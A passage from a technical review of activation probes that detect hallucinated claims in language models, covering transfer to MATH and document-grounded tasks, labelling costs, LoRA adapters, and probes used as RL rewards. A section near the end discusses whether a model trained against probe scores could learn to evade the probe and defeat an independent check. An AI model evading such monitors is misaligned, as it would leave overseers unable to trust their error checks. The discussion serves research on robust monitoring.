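Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes, which had been trained only to detect hallucinated entities, on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They gave each solution the highest probe score among its tokens, since a solution has no entities to mark, and labeled it 1 if its final answer was wrong.

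| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: AUC | Recall | Llama-3.3-70B: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 16% | 0.78 | 43% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 58% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 57% | 0.86 | 69% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.88 | 69% | 0.88 | 65% |

Recall is measured at a 10% false positive rate. The paper suggests that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. This would be surprising, because most of the probes Azizian and colleagues trained failed outside their own task. But a probe could get the same results by recognising hard problems, because each problem has one solution and one label, as in trivia.

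Length could also help, because the score is a maximum. Suppose that token scores are independent and follow the same distribution in right and wrong solutions, so that they carry no information about errors. If wrong solutions have k times as many tokens as right ones, the highest score in a pair is in the wrong solution with probability

AUC = k/(k + 1)

If wrong solutions were twice as long as correct ones, length alone would give an AUC of 0.67. They would have to be more than five times as long to reach 0.85, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. Length combined with a general signal of difficulty might explain it.

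Comparing the probe's scores on several solutions to the same problem would separate these explanations. If it scores wrong solutions higher than correct ones of similar length, it must detect more than the problem's difficulty. A stricter test would check whether the highest-scoring token falls in the first wrong step. For now, the MATH result shows that the probes respond to more than suspicious names and dates, but it doesn't show that they detect mistakes in reasoning.

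The MATH test also differs greatly from checking ordinary prose for reasoning errors. The error "six years apart" is one phrase in a paragraph of recalled facts, and the two dates before it are correct. The test can't show whether a probe would single out that phrase.

### Contradicting a supplied document

When a model summarises a document, its claims are labelled by whether they match the document, even if the document is wrong. Suppose a user supplies a biography that wrongly dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1921. A summary that repeats 1921 is faithful but false, and one that gives the correct year, 1911, is unfaithful. A probe trained on facts about the world should flag the first summary and pass the second, while a probe trained on faithfulness should do the opposite.

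CH-Wang and colleagues edited the source text in some of their data so that it contradicted the response. In one example, the response says that Elvis was among the most famous musicians of the 20th century, but the edited source describes him as one of the least well-known. This made the response a hallucination under their definition.

The main experiments used Llama-2-13B's responses to three tasks, in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. In one news summary, the model wrote that forecasters expected "six to 11" hurricanes, but the figure in the article was six to nine. The table shows F1 for marking the right spans, with partial credit for overlap. The random baseline flags tokens at whatever rate works best.

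| Task | Random baseline | Best probe | Expert annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue based on a supplied fact | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Restaurant descriptions from data | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The probe's F1 was highest on dialogue, but it also beat random flagging by the smallest margin there. The expert's low score on summaries is partly due to disagreement about where a hallucinated span begins and ends. Probes trained on examples of the same task can evidently detect unsupported spans about as well as a person.

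In the tests on summaries, probes at every layer were worse at detecting statements that contradicted the source than statements that added something it didn't mention. The researchers suggest that the model adds something when it fails to find the information it needs, while it may contradict the source because it has misread the information. A misreading might leave less sign of uncertainty in the hidden state.

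Finding the start of an unsupported span is much harder still. Gupta and Buscaldi tested this on Mistral-7B responses from part of RAGTruth. Among classifiers that read Mistral's own hidden states, the one with the highest F1 found 21% of the tokens that began a hallucination, and 41% of the tokens it marked did begin one. Classifiers that read the hidden states of Gemma 2, a smaller model, did somewhat better. One of the two best found 32%, and 40% of the tokens it marked did begin a hallucination. The test contained only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, so the two classifiers found about 12 and 18 of them.

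*Grounding Probes* comes closest to testing a world-knowledge probe on document-based errors. Its probes trained on whether answers to questions were correct, without any documents, reached AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.72, despite having at least 100,000 training examples. On the same test, its main probes, trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with the source documents in view, reached 0.88 to 0.89, though they did worse on summaries (0.77 to 0.84) than on the other two tasks.

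The two groups of probes also differed in other ways, including the layer and the numerical precision of the model. Adjusting for the largest of these differences narrows the gap in AUC to between 0.08 and 0.21. A detector that recognised only the task would have an AUC of about 0.73 here, and Dubanowska and colleagues found this shortcut on RAGTruth. The question-answering probes did no better than such a detector, so their results are weak evidence that they detected unsupported statements at all.

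A probe trained on trivia is a poor choice for checking summaries or answers based on retrieved documents. It might still be useful alongside a faithfulness probe, because a faithful summary can repeat a falsehood from its source.

### Falsehoods the model has learned

A probe that detects missing knowledge should catch details the model invents but miss misconceptions it has learned. If a model doesn't know Marie Curie's address in Paris and makes one up, its hidden state may reflect that it is guessing. If it has read many times the false claim that she discovered radioactivity, its hidden state when repeating the claim may be much like its state when recalling a true fact.

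*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. In its tests, detectors based on internal states did much worse on hallucinations that draw on what the model knows about the subject (AUCs from 0.48 to 0.69 for LLaMA) than on those that don't.

"Thorium" in the Curie biography could be such an error. Curie studied thorium and found that it was radioactive, so it makes sense that the model would associate the two. The model might name radium if asked again, so this differs somewhat from having learned a falsehood. But it shows that true facts a model has learned can lead to errors, as missing facts can.

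*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. These errors are closer to false beliefs, and all four types of detector in the study struggled with them. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or more common. The detectors improved when the researchers added hidden states from a second model, since different models often have different self-consistent errors. This suggests that probes could help catch such errors by reading another model's text, though both models will probably share misconceptions that are common on the web.

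Some evidence suggests that labelled probes can catch part of what repeated sampling misses. Semantic entropy is low whenever a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. In the TriviaQA test by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the linear probe had 0.92 and 0.95. One explanation is that the larger model repeats more of its wrong answers and the probe still detects many of them. The probe could do this by recognising the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, without detecting any doubt about the particular answer. Orgad and colleagues also give examples of questions that a model got wrong in most of 30 attempts, where their probe picked out the occasional right answer. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this works.

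Training can also make a model's own errors more familiar to it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model reasons at length and is rewarded if its final answer is right. The reward reinforces all of the reasoning, including any false statements. They turned false statements from rewarded reasoning into multiple-choice questions, each with the false statement as one of four options, and gave the questions to versions of the model saved before and after the statement was reinforced.

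Across six models, the share of questions on which the model chose its earlier falsehood rose by 4.83 percentage points. It rose by 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Falsehoods that the model had retracted later in its reasoning had almost as much effect as those it had not retracted. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options, models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it.

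This matters for probes because training could make a guess look like a recalled fact, which would lower the probe's score even though the claim was still false. But Atmakuru and Goyal measured answers and token probabilities, not hidden states, and a rise of about 5 points leaves most of these falsehoods far from firm beliefs. They also caution that a model that picks a falsehood from a list might not write it unprompted. The direct test would be to run a probe on the same false statements before and after training, and compare the change in their scores with the change for statements the training never reinforced.

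### When the mix of errors changes

The correction for a new base rate assumes that false items keep the same distribution of scores. That distribution depends on what kinds of error they are. If type k makes up a share m_k of all errors, and L_k is how many times more often a false item of that type gets a particular score than a true item does, then

odds given the score = odds from the base rate × Σ m_k L_k

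A change in the shares m_k changes the meaning of the score even if the base rate stays the same.

In an invented example, a probe gives each item either a high or low score. It gives the high score to 80% of fabricated details, 10% of learned falsehoods and 10% of true items, so it can't distinguish learned falsehoods from true items. Two collections each contain 1,000 items, including 200 false ones.

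| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated details | 150 | 50 |
| Learned falsehoods | 50 | 150 |
| False items with a high score | 125 | 55 |
| True items with a high score | 80 | 80 |
| Share of high-scoring items that are false | 61% | 41% |
| Share of low-scoring items that are false | 9% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A probe calibrated on collection A would output a high score of 0.61 and a low score of 0.09. On collection B, the high score overstates the risk and the low score understates it, which gives an ECE of 0.09. Correcting for the base rate doesn't help, because the base rate is 20% in both collections. Platt scaling on labelled items from collection B would restore calibration by moving the scores to 0.41 and 0.17, but the AUC would stay at 0.59.

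The low scores are more worrying because they include many false items, 75 in collection A and 145 in collection B. A reader who checks only the flagged items would miss nearly three quarters of the errors in collection B.

The results on self-consistent errors suggest that such a shift could happen in practice. If larger models make fewer scattered errors but just as many repeated ones, repeated errors become a larger share of the total. Harder prompts might raise the larger model's overall error rate to match the smaller model's, but they wouldn't necessarily restore the same mix of scattered and repeated errors.

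## What can be done with few or no long-form labels?

Someone with only a trivia-trained probe can improve it without labelling tens of thousands of claims. The easiest way is to reuse labels that other researchers have published. Labelling about 2,000 new responses takes more work, but it fits the probe to the texts it will check. Both methods still require a small labelled sample of those texts, because testing on one is the only way to tell whether the probe works on them.

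### Borrowed and mixed training data

The annotations that Obeso and colleagues released describe texts, so they don't depend on any one model's hidden states. A researcher can run the same texts through a different model, save its hidden state at each labelled token and fit a probe to those states, even though that model didn't write the texts. A probe trained this way for Mistral-Small-24B came within 0.02 AUC of one trained on Mistral's own text. The main Llama probes were also trained mostly on text from other sources, with no more than 10,000 of their roughly 25,000 training responses coming from the model being probed.

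The costs below assume about $0.70 to annotate one long response, which is what Obeso and colleagues paid.

| Training data | New labelling cost | AUC on LongFact (linear probes unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia only | None | About 0.10 below training on long responses |
| Another model's annotated responses | None | Within 0.02 of using the model's own (one model tested, probe type not stated) |
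| 2,000 of the model's own long responses | $1,400 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| 22,000 long responses from five models and 3,000 trivia answers | $15,400 | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The last two rows involve different models, so they are only weak evidence about the value of extra data. Still, eleven times as many long responses seem to have produced a fairly small improvement. I would start with the released annotations and pay for new ones only if a test shows they are needed.

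Training data borrowed from a weaker model may work less well for a much newer one. If the newer model's errors are mostly ones it repeats every time, a training set full of mistakes that vary from one answer to the next contains too few examples of repeated errors.

Trivia labels are still worth keeping. Obeso and colleagues found that training on a mixture of long and short responses gave the best overall performance, though they don't report separate figures for the mixture. Overall performance includes short answers, where probes trained only on long texts had lost a little AUC, so the mixture may not improve results on long texts. They also didn't test a lot of trivia with a few hundred long responses, the mixture that would interest most people here.

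### Choosing what to label

If the budget covers only a few hundred responses, their variety may matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested this on three other kinds of probe, which detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty measured the probes' accuracy after training them on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models.

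Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes and harmful content but 164 for instruction-following.

The difference came mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on another. When the training examples matched the kind of conversation in the test, m was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. An unjustified refusal and a contradiction of a supplied document are both failures to follow an instruction, but training a probe to detect one evidently doesn't help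 it much in detecting the other.

None of these probes detects hallucinations, so their numbers don't carry over to probes that do. Checkervarty cites an earlier finding that truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, but kept improving as datasets were added. Hallucination probes seem to need few new labels when the subject changes, since the probes of Obeso and colleagues worked on unseen health questions. A new type of error seems to require many more, since probes for facts about the world did poorly on contradictions of a document. A small set of labels should therefore probably cover fabricated citations, wrong dates, false relations and repeated misconceptions before it covers more subjects.

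A modest labelled set is enough to check whether a probe trained on one type of error detects others. One can tag each false item by its type of error, train a probe on one type together with correct items, and test it on the other types with different correct items. If AUC barely falls on the other types, more examples of the first type are enough. If it falls to near 0.5, the training set needs examples of the other types too.

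Using a language model to write prompts is safer than using it to write errors. It can write questions likely to produce each type of mistake, and the model under test can then answer them. Training the probe on the resulting mistakes avoids teaching it to recognise planted ones.

### Adding adapters to the probe

A linear probe can only read the hidden state it is given. The stronger probes of Obeso and colleagues also change how the model computes that state, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

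W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the rank is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts A and B along with the probe's weights to make hidden states for false and correct items easier to separate.

Adapters improved results even with little data. For the three models with only 2,000 labelled responses each, adapters raised AUC on LongFact from 0.82–0.85 to 0.87–0.89, and recall at a 10% false positive rate from 54–58% to 62–68%.

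To limit the adapters' effect on what the model writes, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_KL

L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted model's next-token probabilities q and the original model's probabilities p, averaged over tokens. For one token, it is the sum of q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)) over every candidate token v, which is 0 when the two models' probabilities are the same. If the original model gives two candidates a probability of 0.50 each and the adapted model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005. If the adapted model gives them 0.725 and 0.275 instead, the divergence is 0.105.

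The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's.

| Set-up | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty with λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
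| Adapters, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With λ at 0.5, the probe keeps 90% of the gain in AUC and the model writes about as well as before. A weak penalty is not enough to preserve writing quality. Most of the paper's headline results for adapters used a different weak penalty, based on ordinary next-token prediction, and the model trained that way won only 34% of its comparisons. The AUCs in those headline results were measured on the original model's text, so they don't show how well the probe would work on the altered model's text.

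People who check finished texts can avoid the problem by leaving the writing model unchanged and running the text through a second copy with adapters. This requires an extra pass, but changes to how the second copy writes don't matter because it isn't used for writing.

### What this accuracy allows

Obeso and colleagues blocked SimpleQA answers in which the probe scored any token above 0.5. For Llama-3.3-70B, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4% but reduced the share of questions attempted from 76.1% to 19.1%. These probes had adapters and the stronger KL penalty.

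Consider 1,000 questions. Without the probe, the model attempts 761 and gets 212 right and 549 wrong. With it, the model attempts 191 and gets 96 right and 95 wrong. The share of correct answers lost is

1 − (0.504 × 19.1) / (0.279 × 76.1) = 0.55

This is slightly worse than the "∼50%" loss Obeso and colleagues report. The same calculation for the other models gives losses between 46% and 71%.

| Model | Attempts without probe | Attempts with probe | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
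|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 71% | 87% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the system blocks about four wrong answers for each correct one. That may be a good trade-off on SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and the probe blocked the same shares of right and wrong answers as on SimpleQA, then out of 1,000 answers it would block 492 correct ones and 83 wrong ones. It would probably block fewer correct answers in practice, because easier facts should get lower scores.

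The probe blocks 55% of correct answers, a very high false positive rate given how well it does on TriviaQA. This may be partly because SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, which the annotator tends to label as hallucinated. A false alarm on any word also blocks the whole answer.

This rule would stop nearly every long response at some point. A more useful system would act only on the doubtful item and keep the rest.

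### Probes as training rewards

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, built such a system for Gemma-3-12B and then used probes to train the model itself. *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, describes four steps:

1. A probe estimates whether each token belongs to the same entity as the one before it, which divides the text into spans. Its AUC was 0.88.
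2. A second probe estimates whether the entity in each span is hallucinated.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the system asks the model whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and the model writes a short addition. In one example, Gemma had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and the trained model added that he won it seven times.
4. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, so the model learns to write additions that score well.

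This approach needs plenty of long-form labels at the start. Google's Gemini checked about five million entities in nearly 77,000 responses.

Goodfire reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The average counts per response, over three training runs, show where it comes from.

| Stage | Hallucinations per response |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model writing without additions | 15.8 |
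| Trained model with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After subtracting resolved errors and adding true claims wrongly changed | 7.4 |

Training alone reduced hallucinations by only 10%. Most of the gain appeared when the system inserted additions into the text, perhaps because they made the model more cautious about what it wrote next. The number of entities fell by only 7%, so the model wasn't mainly avoiding errors by making fewer claims. Even without reinforcement learning, the original model had 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the probes and inserted its own additions.

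The 58% of errors counted as resolved include those the model retracted, although the false claims remain in the text above the retractions. Of the errors that the probes caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. Gemini supplied the training and test labels, so the probes and the test could share its mistakes, though the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

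False alarms became more harmful after training. The system wrongly flagged about one true claim per response. The original model kept 29% to 44% of these claims, but the trained model changed or withdrew nearly all of them because the reward rules never reward keeping a claim. In about 3% of responses, a mistaken addition disrupted the rest of the text. For example, after wrongly withdrawing its statement that a real court case existed, the model kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

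The paper plots calibration curves and describes the probes as well calibrated, but gives no ECE. The curves come from held-out responses to the same kinds of prompt as the training data, with spans supplied by Gemini. The full system's precision of 85% to 88% is compatible with good calibration, because the flagged items all score between 0.7 and 1, but this is a loose check and doesn't test a probe trained on trivia.

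### Can the model learn to evade the probe?

Rewarding a model for good probe scores could train it to make errors the probe misses instead of making fewer errors. Goodfire's researchers reply, in their own account of *Features as Rewards*, that the reward probes read hidden states from a frozen copy of the original model. The training updates don't pass through the probes, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own hidden states.

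They also ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states and used the scores to choose among 32 possible additions. The rates of successful correction and retraction were almost the same as with the frozen copy. The detection probes also still worked fairly well after training. When the system recorded additions without inserting them, the probes caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after. When it inserted them, the share fell from 62% to about 56%, which might mean the remaining errors were harder to detect.

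This is decent evidence that the reward probes still worked after 360 training steps. It is weaker evidence about hallucination probes, because the rewards came from scores for corrections and retractions, not from lowering the hallucination score. A frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from learning wording that the probe wrongly scores as accurate.

*It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Nanda, 2026) sets out a broader objection, that developers who train on internal signals may lose an independent test of whether the training worked. Nanda, who co-wrote the entity-probe paper with Obeso and colleagues, thinks the research is worthwhile anyway, and worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe during training than about using a frozen one. After training with a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one, but repeated retraining might leave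 a model that is hard to probe at all. A commenter on the post argues that reinforcement learning could be worse than passing updates through the probe, because the model might learn to evade other probes too. Nanda replies that nobody knows yet and that people should run the experiments.

A sensible precaution is to train a second probe on different labels and not use it to train the model. If the first probe's scores improve but the second probe and human checkers find as many errors as before, the model has probably just learned to score well on the first probe.

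### A procedure for someone with a trivia-trained probe

The steps below are a suggestion based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. **Collect about 200 long responses** from the model and the kind of prompt that the probe will face. Annotating them would cost about $140 at the price above. Label every checkable item, and record its position, its length in tokens, its type and, if it is false, the type of error. Keep "can't confirm" as a separate label.
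2. **Check some labels by hand.** About 300 randomly chosen items would give a rough estimate of how often the annotator flags true claims. Reading 20 responses in full would also reveal errors that it never marked.
3. **Split the sample by response.** Use half to make decisions and leave the other half untouched until the end. Splitting by item would put claims from the same text on both sides and make the results look better than they are.
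4. **Score every item with the trivia probe and with perplexity.** Compute AUC within responses and recall at 10% false positives. A probe that can't beat perplexity isn't worth keeping in its current form.
5. **Plot the scores against the labels.** Start with one calibration curve for all items, then draw the curves in the table.

| Plot | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Average score and share of false items, by quarter of the response | A gap between the two lines that widens towards the end |
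| False flags per correct item, by number of items in the response | A rate that rises in responses with more items |
| Calibration curve for each type of item, such as dates, names and citations | Scores that are too high for one type and too low for another |
| Recall for each type of error, at one threshold | Recall close to the false positive rate |

When recall is 60% in a group with 100 false items, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and larger if the items come from only a few responses. Small dips in these plots are therefore not a reason to change anything.

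Recalibration is appropriate if the probe ranks items well within responses and only the level of the scores is wrong. Platt scaling corrects an error that affects all items. If the error depends on an item's position, length or type, the recalibration can include a term for that factor or use separate constants, because all three factors are known when the probe is in use.

Rescaling can't correct for the type of error, because a user learns the type only after checking the claim. If the probe misses repeated misconceptions, for example, it needs retraining with examples of them. It also needs retraining if its AUC within responses is no better than perplexity's.

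Retraining can start with the released long-form annotations and the existing trivia labels. If those aren't enough, the next step is to add the model's own responses in batches of 500, at about $350 per batch, using prompts that produce the errors the probe misses. This can stop when another batch no longer improves the results on the first half of the sample. The calibration then needs refitting, because the new training mixture has a different base rate, and the finished probe gets a single run on the untouched half. If it ranks claims well there but its probabilities are still unreliable, its scores are suitable only for deciding which claims to check first.
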